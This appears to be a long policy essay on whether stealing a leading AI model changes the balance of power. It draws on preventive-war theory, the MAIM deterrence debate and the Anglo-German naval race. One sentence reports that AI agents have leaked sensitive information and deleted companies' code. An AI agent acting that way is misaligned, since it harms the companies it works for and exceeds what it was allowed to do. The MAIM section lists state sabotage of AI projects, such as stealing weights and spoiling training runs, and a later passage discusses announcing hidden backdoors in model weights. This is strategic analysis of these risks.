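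Chinese factories had about two million industrial robots in operation in 2024, more than five times as many as American factories, which complicates Ding's picture of China as a slow adopter of technology. A model good at controlling machines might therefore be adopted faster in China, while one that mainly helps office staff would probably spread faster in the United States, where cloud services are more common.

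CSIS also notes that American companies increasingly rely on Chinese models. Airbnb, for example, uses Alibaba's Qwen for customer service. This current evidence strengthens Ding's historical case. If adoption is what counts, and anyone can download a good model for free, then stealing a slightly better one adds little for most ordinary businesses.

AI may spread faster than electricity did, because staff can start using a chatbot without waiting for cables to be laid to every workshop. Microsoft claims that no general-purpose technology has ever spread faster, though the company sells AI and has an interest in saying so. But reorganising work around a tool takes longer than starting to use it. In a 2026 survey by the consultancy Deloitte of companies that already used AI, almost a quarter made at least moderate use of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. Only one in five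 had mature arrangements for supervising them.

*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), the source of those figures, follows earlier writers in dividing the AI contest into five races. Countries compete to develop the most advanced AI, use it across their economies, dominate the world's AI markets, and apply it in their armed forces and intelligence services, and all of them must avoid a large AI disaster. A stolen model moves the thief forward in the race to develop AI and gives it a better tool for the economic and military races, but doesn't ensure that the thief uses it well.

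Jackson borrows Ding's distinction between a sprint to advanced AI and the marathon of adoption that follows, and he adds the harm caused by accidents. AI agents have already leaked sensitive information and deleted companies' code. If such accidents become common, a country that manages them well could overtake one that got the technology first. This probably puts a thief at a disadvantage, because the original developer has watched its model go wrong for months and knows some of the ways it fails, which a thief in a hurry would have to learn from its own accidents.

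### What if the model can do the research?

Ding concedes that AI could differ from earlier technologies if it speeds up its own improvement (recursive self-improvement). A thief would then get much more of what the developer has. A model that can design experiments and write training code contains part of the developer's know-how, and the thief could use it to help build its successor. That successor might design better chips and weapons and advise factories on how to use AI. One component of power would then help produce all the others, which would at least provide a mechanism for the monopoly Arnold fears.

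Ding describes an experiment at OpenAI in which three engineers set out to make a product without writing any code by hand. For a time they spent every Friday cleaning up the AI's bad work. Their main job became designing the environments in which AI agents worked, giving the agents incentives and checking the results. Ding concludes that spreading such changes through a whole economy or army will take time.

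That's a reasonable conclusion about an economy, but an economy may be the wrong comparison for a theft. The OpenAI team had to change the habits of three people. A government that wanted to automate AI research would have to reorganise a few laboratories full of programmers, who would probably adopt AI more easily than anyone else in the country. Slow adoption elsewhere wouldn't protect the leader if the laboratories adopted it first and their improved models made the rest of the work easier.

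The Council on Foreign Relations expected that, if trends continued, AI systems would be able to complete week-long projects on their own in 2026 and businesses would use them for research with little supervision. Such a system could run many experiments without a researcher watching it.

Chips could still limit the gain, because researchers have to run experiments to find out which ideas work. Suppose that the thief's laboratory would double its models' task length every six months without the stolen model. The model does the thinking and programming ten times as fast as the staff, but it can't make the chips run experiments any faster. If waiting for experiments used to take half of the laboratory's time, each step forward now takes

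0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 10 = 0.55

of the time it took before. The doubling time falls from 6 to 3.3 months, and the thief gradually overtakes a leader whose models double every four months. But if the laboratory has few chips and used to spend 80 per cent of its time waiting, each step takes 0.8 + 0.2 ÷ 10 = 0.82 of the old time. The doubling time is then 4.9 months. The thief still falls behind, though only by a factor of about 1.5 in a year instead of 2.

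These invented numbers probably overstate the benefit of the theft. A laboratory whose own models are seven months behind would already get some of the speed-up from them, and the leader could respond by putting more chips into research. But the example shows why people who agree about what a stolen model can do may disagree about how valuable it is. If ideas and programming limit the pace of AI research, a theft could remove most of the leader's advantage. If experiments limit it, the country with more chips stays ahead even when both have the same model. Compute share is then the best guide to how much the theft matters, even though the theft wouldn't change it.

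Faster progress would also make each month of lead matter more. When task length doubles every four months, a seven-month lead is a 3.4-fold advantage. If AI research sped up until task length doubled every month, the same lead would be a 128-fold advantage, and a theft could wipe it out in a day. The stolen model would also become outdated much sooner, since a copy that the thief couldn't improve would be 16-fold behind after four months.

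The Asia Society doubts that there is any finish line at which one country wins. It describes artificial general intelligence as a "rapidly evolving ecosystem" that competitors will be able to replicate, and points out that America's monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted only four years. This is fair evidence that monopolies end, but it is less reassuring because four years is a very long time in AI. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubled every four months throughout, a country four years ahead would have models that could handle tasks 4,096 times as long. A leader that expected to hold even a small part of such a lead could see a theft as the loss of far more than seven months of work.

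## Would a leader losing its AI lead attack to keep it?

Organski and Kugler expected the weaker, dissatisfied state to start the war. But a leader whose advantage is shrinking also has a reason to attack, because it can either fight now, while it is still ahead, or face the same rival later on worse terms. A war started for this reason is called a preventive war. A preventive attacker may face no immediate threat, whereas a government that starts a preemptive war thinks the enemy is about to strike first.

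Jack Levy, a political scientist at Rutgers University, has studied preventive war since the 1980s, including in *Preventive War: Concept and Propositions* (2011). He treats "better now than later" as one motive for war rather than a type of war. That makes sense because leaders rarely fight for a single reason, so the useful question about any war is how much the fear of decline contributed to it.

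Declining states usually arm faster, look for allies, strike a bargain or accept second place rather than start a war. War becomes tempting when the rising state can't credibly promise to behave well once it is stronger. Suppose a leader would win a war today with probability 0.7 but in five years with probability only 0.5, and that fighting would do it damage worth 0.1, where all the benefits in dispute are worth 1. If a war settles the matter for good, fighting now is worth 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6. If the leader waits and the division of benefits comes to match strength, it ends up with about 0.5.

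A deal that left the leader with 0.6 permanently would avoid the war. The rival would sign it today, since it has only a 0.3 chance of winning a war. But in five years it would have an even chance and would probably ask for more. The leader can foresee this, so it may attack even if the rival sincerely wants peace.

### The declining state attacks first

Dale Copeland turned this reasoning into a general theory of major war in *The Origins of Major War* (2000). In his dynamic differentials theory, dominant military powers that expect a steep decline start major wars, while rising states try to avoid them because they expect to be stronger later. This answers a question that Organski and Kugler left open: why a challenger growing faster than the leader would attack before overtaking it.

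| | Organski and Kugler | Copeland |
|---|---|---|
| Who attacks | The challenger | A leading military power in decline |
| Motive | Too small a share of the benefits | Fear of future weakness |
| Timing | Around parity | Before the rival becomes too strong |
| What makes war less likely | A satisfied challenger or a large lead | A decline that looks shallow or reversible |

In Copeland's theory, a decline is dangerous only if it looks both deep and inevitable. He distinguishes between military power, economic power and potential power, meaning the population, land and resources that a country could later turn into output. A state that leads in all three can often reverse a military decline by spending more. But if it leads only in military power, it has good reason to expect its rival to overtake it and stay ahead.

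Whether a declining state attacks also depends on the number of great powers. If there are several, an attacker has to worry that the others will join forces against it, or stay out and gain while it exhausts itself. A declining state therefore needs to be much stronger than each of its rivals before war looks worthwhile. If there are only two great powers, it has one opponent to beat and might attack even when the two are about equal. Waltz found a world of two great powers reassuring because each always knows where the threat comes from. In Copeland's theory, such a world is also worrying because no third power is strong enough to make a declining state hesitate.

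His theory is hard to test because historians have to infer leaders' expectations from what they wrote and said. A leader who wants a war for other reasons can easily describe it as self-defence against a future threat.

### Germany's fear of Russia in 1914

Germany had probably the best army in Europe in 1914, but Russia had about two and a half times as many people, far more land and a fast-growing economy. Russia also planned to greatly expand its army by 1917 and was building railways that would bring its troops to the German border sooner. Germany's war plan depended on Russia mobilizing slowly, because most of the German army was supposed to defeat France in about six weeks and then turn east. Better Russian railways could ruin that plan even if the Russian army stayed the same size.

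German leaders privately discussed Russia's rise and the case for fighting early. In December 1912 Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff, told the Kaiser that if war was unavoidable, then "the sooner the better". In the spring of 1914, according to the foreign minister's later account, Moltke urged a preventive war before Russia finished arming. During the July crisis the chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, told an aide that the future belonged to Russia.

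Copeland's theory explains this fear better than Organski's, because Germany was stronger than Russia and expected to decline relative to it. But Germany was also the rising challenger to Britain, its rival at sea, so a defender of Organski can count the same war as a success for his theory by comparing Germany with Britain instead of Russia.

Two facts fit Copeland's theory less well. First, Germany didn't attack in 1905, when it had a much better opportunity because Russia had just lost a war to Japan and was in the middle of a revolution. One answer is that the theory explains war by fear of decline rather than by opportunity, and German leaders had little decline to fear while Russia was so weak. Second, Russia should have wanted to wait in 1914, but it ordered general mobilisation before Germany did. Copeland argues that German leaders manoeuvred Russia into moving first so that Russia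 would take the blame. Some of them did care about who would look like the aggressor, but Russian leaders also had their own reasons to support Serbia, and Austria-Hungary wanted to crush Serbia whatever happened to the Russian army.

The outcome supports Copeland's point about third parties. Germany defeated Russia and forced it to accept a harsh peace in March 1918, but then lost the war to the rest of the coalition.

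### China's first bomb, 1963–64

Half a century later, the United States expected China to acquire nuclear weapons and considered using force to stop it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) cites the episode as evidence that governments afraid of a rival's rise consider extreme measures. The episode supports that claim, but the United States decided against using force.

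In July 1963 President Kennedy instructed Averell Harriman, his envoy in Moscow, to find out whether Nikita Khrushchev would help restrain China's nuclear programme or tolerate American action against it. Khrushchev showed no interest. In 1964 Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, argued that a small Chinese arsenal wouldn't change the balance of power enough to justify the risks of an attack. President Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers agreed in September that they would rather let China test a bomb than attack without provocation. China held the test on 16 October.

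Each part of the argument for a preventive attack on China's nuclear programme was weak. The United States had thousands of nuclear weapons and a far larger economy, so its relative decline looked small. An attack would probably have only delayed the programme, and it might have led to a war with China or a crisis with the Soviet Union. American analysts also wrongly expected the first bomb to use plutonium rather than enriched uranium, so a strike on the suspected plutonium works might have missed the enrichment plant. A later war was not inevitable either, and relations improved enough for President Nixon to visit Beijing in 1972.

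One decision can't show that leaders will always be this cautious. In 1981 Israel bombed an unfinished nuclear reactor in Iraq, a much weaker country that couldn't retaliate effectively. Together, the two cases suggest that leaders are likely to attack when an attack looks effective and low-risk, but not from fear of a rival's new technology alone.

### Would an AI monopoly be worth a war?

The most direct application of these ideas to AI is *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by Burdette and Demelash of RAND, an American research organisation. They used three scenarios to examine whether states might go to war to secure the advantages of AGI or deny them to rivals. They concluded that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, but that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival's.

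According to the newsletter Import AI, leaders in the framework weigh four main variables: what kind of shift in power to expect, how well different ways of preventing it would work, what losses and expense these would bring, and whether conflict with the rival is inevitable anyway. An attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect fast change and a lasting advantage for whoever develops it first.

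A simple rule, which is not part of the RAND framework, shows how these variables interact. Let d be what the leader would lose if the rival caught up and exploited its new strength, q the probability that the rival would exploit it, and s the probability that an attack would stop the rival from catching up. An attack costs c. It makes sense only if

s × q × d > c.

Here are some invented values, with the cost of an attack at 0.2 and everything the leader has worth 1:

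| What the leader believes | d | q | s | s × q × d | Attack? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rival gains seven months | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.01 | No |
| The rival gains a large economic and military advantage | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.10 | No |
| The rival gains a decisive, lasting advantage | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.41 | Yes |
| The same, but an attack would probably fail | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.08 | No |

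The values of q and d depend heavily on judgement, and only the leader's beliefs differ between the second and third rows. A war that might turn nuclear would cost far more than 0.2, so the leader would not attack in the third row either unless it expected the war to stay limited.

A state might fight harder to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one, because a state that already has AGI knows that the technology works and what it can do. AGI might also have given it better weapons, which would raise s and lower c. A state trying to prevent a monopoly has to guess whether a foreign laboratory is close to success, and it may find out too late.

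The United States, by contrast, did not attack the Soviet Union to keep its four-year nuclear monopoly. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that even the philosopher Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes. The American restraint fits Copeland's reasoning, because the United States was also far ahead economically and could expect to stay strong after the Soviet Union had its own bomb.

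A theft from an American company today would resemble that case more than Germany's in 1914. The United States has more chips than China and keeps improving its models, so the loss looks neither deep nor inevitable. China has about four times as many people, which could make a longer American decline look harder to reverse, but the theft wouldn't cause that decline. Only a government that had expected its AI lead to grow into lasting dominance would see the theft as the sort of decline Copeland had in mind.

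Burdette and Demelash's finding about monopolies is also less alarming in the case of a theft, because once the rival has a working copy, the leader has no monopoly left to preserve. The temptation to attack should therefore be strongest before a theft, when the leader suspects one is coming, or soon afterwards, if the leader thinks the rival needs more time to use the copy.

### What if the laggard attacks?

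The state that is behind in AI can also fear decline. If a leading country is about to build superintelligence, AI vastly better than humans at almost all cognitive tasks, its rivals may expect to become permanently weaker. That expectation would give them the preventive motive, a reason to attack before they lose ground. *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, builds a theory of deterrence on this fear.

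Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a rival has reason to act whether or not the leader can control its new AI. If the leader loses control, everyone is in danger, and if it keeps control, it could dominate every other state. They therefore expect rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds. If all sides understand this in advance, none will try to seize a monopoly. They call this standoff mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), a deliberate echo of nuclear mutual assured destruction.

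They describe a ladder of increasingly serious actions:

| Level | Examples |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Reading developers' messages; getting into their phones and offices |
| Covert sabotage | Stealing model weights; quietly spoiling training runs; making chips fail more often |
| Overt sabotage | Open cyberattacks on data centres or power plants; deleting code |
| Physical attack | Strikes on data centres or the power plants that supply them |
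| Wider hostilities | Attacks on many data centres; threats to things unrelated to AI |

Covert sabotage looks easy because training runs are unpredictable even when nobody interferes, so engineers may mistake an attack for bad luck. Projects also look hard to protect. Nobody can currently defend a data centre above ground against hypersonic missiles. Building one underground would take three to five times as long, and hackers or corrupt employees could still sabotage it.

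Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, doubts that threatening to attack a rival's AI projects would deter anyone. He argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. In his view, neither would have good enough intelligence to justify starting a war, and there is no obvious point at which to attack. A country that reached superintelligence quickly enough could also block the attack. Worst of all, he thinks, each side would watch the other so nervously that a false alarm could start a war.

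Michael Mazarr of RAND also thinks the comparison with nuclear deterrence is backwards. During the Cold War, each side refrained from attacking because the other could still retaliate, whereas MAIM requires both sides to stay ready to attack first. He would rather the two governments promised not to attack each other's AI programmes and made their own societies harder to damage. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) likewise recommends resilience over trying to win the race or slow it down.

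Hendrycks has answered his critics in a piece with Adam Khoja. In the original proposal, he and his colleagues had already partly answered the point about hundreds of targets. They proposed mainly cyberattacks against particular projects and thought physical strikes would probably be unnecessary. Stopping one training run is far easier than destroying a country's whole AI industry. They also want inspections, so that each side can tell a dangerous project from a data centre that runs ordinary services.

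That reply doesn't solve the problem of the missing threshold. Cheap, covert sabotage is a credible threat, but it may delay a project by only weeks, and the victim may not recognise it as a warning. Destroying data centres would have a larger effect, but Mazarr's objections about escalation would then apply in full. MAIM works best if progress comes in one visible leap from a single large project. Mazarr expects thousands of small steps, uneven across fields, and if he is right, no single step will seem to justify a war.

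The ladder places stealing weights next to sabotage as something a state might do to a threatening project. But a state that can steal each new model has less reason to destroy the laboratory that makes them. Hendrycks and colleagues think it implausible that AI companies could be made secure against a superpower's spies, and they advise states to compete over chips and drones rather than try to be the only one with capable AI. If they're right about security, a lasting monopoly is less likely, and so is an attack to prevent one.

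A laggard might still prefer sabotage to theft in two situations. If AI research speeds up so much that a stolen copy is out of date within weeks, theft won't keep the laggard close enough to the leader. And if the laggard fears that the leader will lose control of its AI, having its own copy won't help.

### How much do beliefs matter?

Karl Mueller, also of RAND, writes in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that AI causes a war only if it gives leaders a motive to use force and deterrence then fails. Writers on AI concentrate on the motive. But hostility between states has always been common and wars between them are rare, so motive alone is a poor guide to the risk.

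Mueller argues that leaders' beliefs about AGI matter more than how fast it is really approaching. If Chinese leaders wrongly thought an American company was a month away from a decisive weapon, they would have the same motive as if it were true. He therefore advises a leading state not to exaggerate the military potential of AGI when its rival already feels insecure. He admits that the American government has limited influence here, because companies have a strong incentive to make bold claims to investors.

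A RAND exercise gives some support to the idea that beliefs matter. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that participants who thought the first country to get AGI would gain an advantage wanted a more aggressive American response. The participants faced no real risk of war, so the exercise is better evidence of the direction of the effect than of its size.

The same beliefs can support both racing to superintelligence and attacking a rival. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, point out that the case for an American race assumes that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that states put survival first. If Chinese leaders accept those assumptions, they have a reason to stop the United States before it succeeds. There is much less reason to race without these assumptions, but an American official who accepts them should expect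 resistance.

Chinese leaders may not believe that current methods will lead to superintelligence. According to *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a larger share of influential people in China than in the United States seem to doubt it. China might also choose to be what Mueller calls a "fast follower", letting American companies make the discoveries, then obtaining them through espionage and trying to use them better than the Americans do. Attacking American laboratories would then be a mistake, because it would cut off China's supply of discoveries.

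This suggests that a theft moves the temptation to attack from the thief to the leader. The thief has less to fear from the leader's progress, while the leader now has to worry about losing its advantage. Whether the total risk rises depends on which of them was closer to attacking before the theft, and nobody can measure that with any confidence.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, October 2026) gives several reasons to doubt that either country would start a preventive war. Superintelligence is still only theoretical, and policymakers may dismiss it as science fiction. Attacks might not eliminate a rival's programme. Both countries have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine one of them going to war to stop research that looks harmless.

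The first reason is probably getting weaker. The same paper quotes President Trump as saying that whoever wins AI wins, which suggests he doesn't see it as science fiction. But saying that is still far from believing that losing would be worse than war. The other two reasons don't depend on scepticism about AI, so they should last longer.

Rendall and colleagues don't find those reasons decisive. The United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and they think a government might do so again if it saw that a rival's AI was rapidly improving itself. They also worry about Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. An AI race could make a crisis there more likely to turn into a war. In such a war, the fear of falling behind would be one motive among several, as it was in 1914.

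AI also makes misjudgement easier because outsiders can't count it the way they count missiles or aircraft. Two governments could look at the same evidence and disagree about who is ahead, and a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival has already broken into its systems.

### What could the leader attack after a theft?

Once a rival has copied the weights, no attack can reliably destroy all of its copies. The files fit on a few hard drives, and the rival can hide duplicates in many places.

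Chips are a more realistic target because they are physical, expensive and concentrated in large buildings. A leader that wanted to reduce the value of a stolen model would attack the thief's data centres or their power supply, or sabotage them through software.

In the earlier example, the thief could run one million copies at once. If an attack destroyed 90 per cent of its chips, it could still run 100,000 copies. That would be enough to serve only one in a thousand of its 100 million office workers at any moment, but more than enough for a hacking unit that needs a thousand copies. To stop that unit by destroying chips, the leader would have to destroy more than 99.9 per cent of them.

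An attack would do least to stop the thief from secretly using the stolen model for military purposes, which is the more urgent danger. It would do more to slow the training of the thief's next model, because training needs many chips working together. This is probably the best military argument for an attack, since it would leave the thief with an ageing copy.

The thief could respond to an attack on its data centres by attacking the leader's, and the leader has more to lose. Suppose the leader can run ten million copies of its AI and the thief can run one million. If each side destroys 90 per cent of the other's chips, the leader keeps its ten-to-one advantage but loses nine million copies, while the thief loses 900,000. Mueller notes that a state losing the AI race might welcome such an exchange. A threat to retaliate against its data centres might therefore fail to deter the weaker side,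 and the stronger side might need to threaten something worse.

Delay further reduces the benefit of attacking. Suppose a theft gives the rival a seven-month gain. If the leader takes three months to discover the theft and another two to prepare a response, only two months of the gain are left to prevent. A war would do as much harm however late it started.

The leader could also make the copy less useful without attacking, for example by tightening export controls on chips. Hendrycks and colleagues propose chips that check their own location or need regular permission to keep working, though this wouldn't affect chips that China makes itself or older chips without these features. They also suggest that companies announce that their model weights contain hidden backdoors. Even a bluff might add to the thief's doubts about the copy.

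The case for force is strongest if the thief uses the copy to automate AI research. The thief would then need a great deal of computing power, and Hendrycks and colleagues think satellites can easily find undeclared data centres. The leader would have a visible target and a reason to fear a large, lasting shift in power. But a data centre training a dangerous new model may look the same from above as one serving customers, so the leader would still need to know what the chips were doing.

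## What did the Anglo-German naval race show about a closing technology gap?

Between 1898 and 1914 Germany tried to narrow Britain's lead in battleships, then the most expensive and advanced weapons in the world. In 1906 Britain launched HMS Dreadnought, which was so much better than earlier battleships that it made most of Britain's own fleet much less valuable. The race is a useful comparison for a leaked AI model because Germany narrowed the gap in one military technology rather than in national power as a whole. War did follow, but not until five years after the two countries had come closest to equality in modern battleships.

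### Tirpitz's risk theory

In 1897 Kaiser Wilhelm II put Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz in charge of the Imperial Naval Office. Tirpitz called Britain Germany's "most dangerous naval enemy" (quoted in *Naval Intelligence from Germany, 1906-1914*). The Reichstag, the German parliament, passed a navy law in 1898 and a second in 1900 that doubled the planned fleet. According to 1914-1918-online's *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912* (2015), Tirpitz wanted two large warships for every three British ones. He expected such a fleet to have a real chance in a defensive war in the North Sea and to push Britain into treating Germany as an equal world power.

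A fleet two-thirds the size of Britain's would still probably lose to it, so the plan depended on making a British victory too costly. *The “Risk Fleet”* (1900), a draft memo from the Imperial Naval Office's budget department, sets out the reasoning. Germany had too few ships and bases overseas to attack British trade. But Britain had no army that could protect the country if the home fleet were destroyed, so it would hesitate to risk that fleet against a strong opponent. Tirpitz also reasoned that even if Britain won, it might lose so many ships that France and Russia could defeat the rest of its fleet.

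Some invented numbers show why the ratio mattered. Suppose Britain has 30 battleships, and France and Russia have 25 between them. By a common rule of thumb for gun battles, a fleet's strength grows with the square of its numbers. If Germany has 20 ships and fights to the end, Britain keeps about

√(30² − 20²) = 22.4 ships,

which is fewer than 25. If Germany has only 10, Britain keeps about 28 and can still face the other two. The memo put the German battle fleet at one-third of Britain's under the first law and two-thirds under the second.

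The German naval office's planners assumed that Britain couldn't respond just by building more ships. They calculated that by 1920 Britain would need replacement ships weighing nearly three times as much as the whole German fleet under the first navy law, and they thought it would struggle to find crews. They badly underestimated how much Britain would pay to stay ahead.

### The danger zone and the fear of another Copenhagen

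The risk theory had an obvious flaw, because Britain would have a reason to destroy the German fleet before it was ready and could do so with few losses. Tirpitz called this period the danger zone, and in 1909 he still thought it would last another five or six years.

The attack he feared had a precedent. In 1807 Britain attacked neutral Copenhagen and eliminated the Danish fleet to keep it out of French hands. Germans feared a repeat so strongly that the historian Steinberg gave the fear a name in *The Copenhagen Complex* (1966).

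*Sir John Fisher and the policy of strategic deterrence, 1904-1908* (Dunley, 2015) argues that Admiral Fisher, who became the professional head of the Royal Navy in October 1904, deliberately fed this fear. Fisher said he told King Edward VII that the navy should sail to Kiel, put two British ships beside each German one and lead the German fleet away. His civilian superior thought he meant it. Dunley found no sign that the Admiralty studied such an attack even briefly, and thinks Fisher wanted the story to spread. Journalists close to Fisher called in print for the destruction of the German fleet.

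The Germans took all this seriously. Wilhelm wanted to prepare quietly for a British attack in the spring of 1905. He had his army and navy staffs plan to seize Denmark, which controls the entrance to the Baltic, and overruled the army's chief of staff to get the troops for it. When a junior British minister said publicly that the Royal Navy would strike first in a war, Wilhelm told the British ambassador that he would probably be asked to enlarge his navy. That summer a British fleet cruised through the Baltic and anchored inshore of the German fleet in heavy fog.

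There is some evidence that the threats worked. In early 1906, during a dispute over Morocco, Wilhelm ordered his diplomats to broadly accept French demands. A senior official recorded that he did so because neither Germany's artillery nor its navy was in any condition to fight. This supports the view that a clear lead keeps the peace, though the state of the artillery had nothing to do with British sea power. However, the same fear led Wilhelm to seek an alliance with Russia and to plan the invasion of a neutral country. British superiority made him more cautious over Morocco, but it also gave him more reason to arm for later crises.

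### How one ship devalued a whole fleet

HMS *Dreadnought*, launched in February 1906, carried ten 12-inch guns and could reach 21.6 knots. Jane's Fighting Ships, the standard reference book, rated it equal to two or three ordinary battleships. The ship gave its name to a new type of battleship. Older battleships now counted for much less, and so did Britain's large lead in them. Germany, which Jane's ranked only fifth among naval powers that year, could compete in the new type almost from the start. Ross's *Dreadnought* (2004) describes the ship as resetting the race to zero, and says Britain accepted this because it expected to build faster than Germany.

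Holding the design back might not have preserved the old lead for long. According to Navy General Board, a naval history site, battleships armed only with big guns had been conceived before *Dreadnought*. The site also reports that Fisher saw the ship's main advantage as value for money.

By the autumn of 1905, Tirpitz had decided to match the British programme. His navy law of 1906 provided for three large ships a year, and the law of 1908 raised this to four a year for the next four years. The yearly figures below come from the History Learning Site and seem to count launches. The running totals and percentages are calculated from them.

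| Year | Launched by Britain | Launched by Germany | British total | German total | German total as % of British |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1906 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1907 | 3 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 1908 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 67 |
| 1909 | 2 | 3 | 8 | 7 | 88 |
| 1910 | 3 | 1 | 11 | 8 | 73 |
| 1911 | 5 | 3 | 16 | 11 | 69 |
| 1912 | 3 | 2 | 19 | 13 | 68 |
| 1913 | 7 | 3 | 26 | 16 | 62 |
| 1914 | 3 | 1 | 29 | 17 | 59 |

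By this count Germany came within Rauch's parity band once, in 1909. The table leaves out battle cruisers, which carried similar guns but gave up armour for speed. Britain had launched three by 1907, and adding only those three would cut Germany's share in 1909 from 88 to 64 per cent.

Older battleships still had value. Suppose Britain had 40 of them and Germany 20 (invented numbers), and that one dreadnought was worth three. In 1909, when Britain had 8 dreadnoughts and Germany 7, Britain's strength would be 40 + 3 × 8 = 64 and Germany's 20 + 3 × 7 = 41, which is 64 per cent of Britain's. That would be a substantial rise from 50 per cent, but well short of the near-parity Germany would have had if the older ships were worthless.

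Naval spending followed a similar pattern. *Great Britain and Germany*, a May 1909 article in the New Zealand archive Papers Past, puts average German naval spending at £4.6 million a year in 1889–98 and £10.9 million in 1899–1908. Winston Churchill, then the minister in charge of the navy, told Parliament that it had reached £22 million by 1911–12 (Hansard, 1912). Britain's spending rose from £31.5 million to £50 million a year during the race, according to World History Encyclopedia's *The Anglo-German Arms Race*.

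The two totals are not quite comparable because each budget covered things the other didn't. Churchill subtracted about £0.5 million from the German figure for items such as port fortifications and lighthouses. The British total of about £44 million in 1911–12 included £3.8 million for pensions, the coastguard and other items with no German equivalent. Without these items, Britain spent roughly £40 million and Germany £21.5 million. Germany had doubled its naval budget in a few years but still spent only a little more than half as much as Britain.

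### The scare of 1909

Britain was slow to react. In December 1907 the Admiralty proposed to cut the next year's construction to one dreadnought and one armoured cruiser. After the German naval law of 1908, it asked for at least six dreadnoughts.

Reports then arrived that Germany was building faster than its own published timetable. According to *Intelligence information and the 1909 naval scare* (Seligmann, 2010), the Admiralty had heard that Germany had ordered battleships in secret, and that by November 1908 its shipyards were assembling materials for ships they weren't due to start until April 1909. It was reasonable to suppose that ships begun early would also be finished early. Ministers warned Parliament that Germany might have 17 dreadnoughts, including battle cruisers, by the spring of 1912. The opposition demanded eight new British ships immediately. The cabinet settled on four,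 with four more if they proved necessary, and Britain eventually built all eight.

By the spring of 1912, Germany had about nine dreadnoughts in service. At least one early start had an innocent explanation. The Schichau shipyard in Danzig had asked for a contract ahead of time so that it wouldn't have to lay off workers.

Many historians have called the scare a fabrication that the navy's supporters used to get more ships. Seligmann disputes this and argues that the Admiralty did have the reports it claimed to have. His account is more worrying than a hoax, because the British had fairly good information about German shipyards and still overestimated how many ships they would finish by nearly a factor of two. Britain paid for its response before anyone could count the finished German ships.

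### Why did Germany fall back?

In 1914 Britain had 45 dreadnoughts and battle cruisers in service or under construction, and Germany had 26, according to 1914-1918-online, which judges that the race was decided almost as soon as it started.

Money was a large part of the reason. Germany was paying for Europe's largest army as well as its second-largest navy, and its national debt doubled between 1900 and 1908. The Reichstag resisted new taxes, while the British government raised them in the People's Budget of 1909 and accepted a constitutional crisis with the House of Lords to do so. Critics inside and outside the German government increasingly favoured the army, especially once Russia began to expand its own, and from 1912 the army took priority over the navy.

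Diplomacy undermined the risk theory before the money ran short. Britain allied with Japan in 1902 and settled its colonial quarrels with France in 1904 and Russia in 1907. Between those two settlements, Japan destroyed most of Russia's fleet. In the earlier example, the 25 French and Russian ships no longer threatened a weakened Britain, so losing many ships while defeating Germany became much less dangerous. Britain could also bring more ships home.

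The two governments tried to negotiate in February 1912, when the British war minister, Richard Haldane, went to Berlin. Germany offered to accept British naval superiority if Britain promised to stay neutral in any war in which Germany couldn't be called the aggressor. Britain refused because its superiority already looked safe and it saw nothing to gain. According to 1914-1918-online, the talks never had a chance, since neither side would accept a disadvantage and Tirpitz could block any deal that limited his fleet.

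Powell's bargaining model helps explain Britain's refusal to promise neutrality. In the model, a leader makes concessions when its rival's chances in a war are improving, but by 1912 Germany's chances at sea were getting worse. Neutrality was also the kind of concession Fearon warns about, because it could have changed the balance of power permanently. If Britain had stayed out while Germany defeated France, it might later have faced a Germany with far more money for ships.

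### What did the theories predict?

| Theory | What it would lead one to expect | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Power transition | War as a dissatisfied Germany draws level | No war in 1909, when modern battleships were most nearly equal; war in 1914, when Germany had fallen behind again |
| Equality deters (Tirpitz's version) | British caution and concessions | Britain outbuilt Germany |
| Balance of power among several states | Other states combine against the main threat | Britain settled with France and Russia |
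| Preventive war | The naval leader strikes before its rival is ready | Fisher talked about it, but the government didn't do it |

Power transition theory fits the naval race badly, but Organski never meant it to apply to a single weapon. Doran, in *Confronting the Principles of the Power Cycle*, says that Germany already equalled Britain in economic and military power by the end of the nineteenth century. Germany also fits the description of a dissatisfied challenger about as well as any state in history. So a supporter of the theory can say that war came at overall parity, even though the naval gap was widening. But that parity had by then lasted well over a decade, so it doesn't explain why war came in 1914.

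The naval race doesn't support Tirpitz's version of the idea that equality deters, either. If one counts only dreadnought battleships, Germany had the two-thirds of British strength he wanted between 1908 and 1912, yet Britain conceded nothing in return. A balance-of-power theorist could fairly answer that two-thirds isn't equality and that Germany remained weaker in other ships. But Germany's attempt to reach equality still provoked a response that made it unattainable. The British reaction fits Waltz's warning that a state's growing strength may lead others to arm and combine against it.

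Britain's restraint also fits Copeland's theory, which expects a leader to attack when its decline looks deep and inevitable. Britain's decline at sea was neither, since Britain could raise taxes, build more ships and find allies. A preventive attack would have risked a European war for an advantage Britain could buy for a few million pounds a year.

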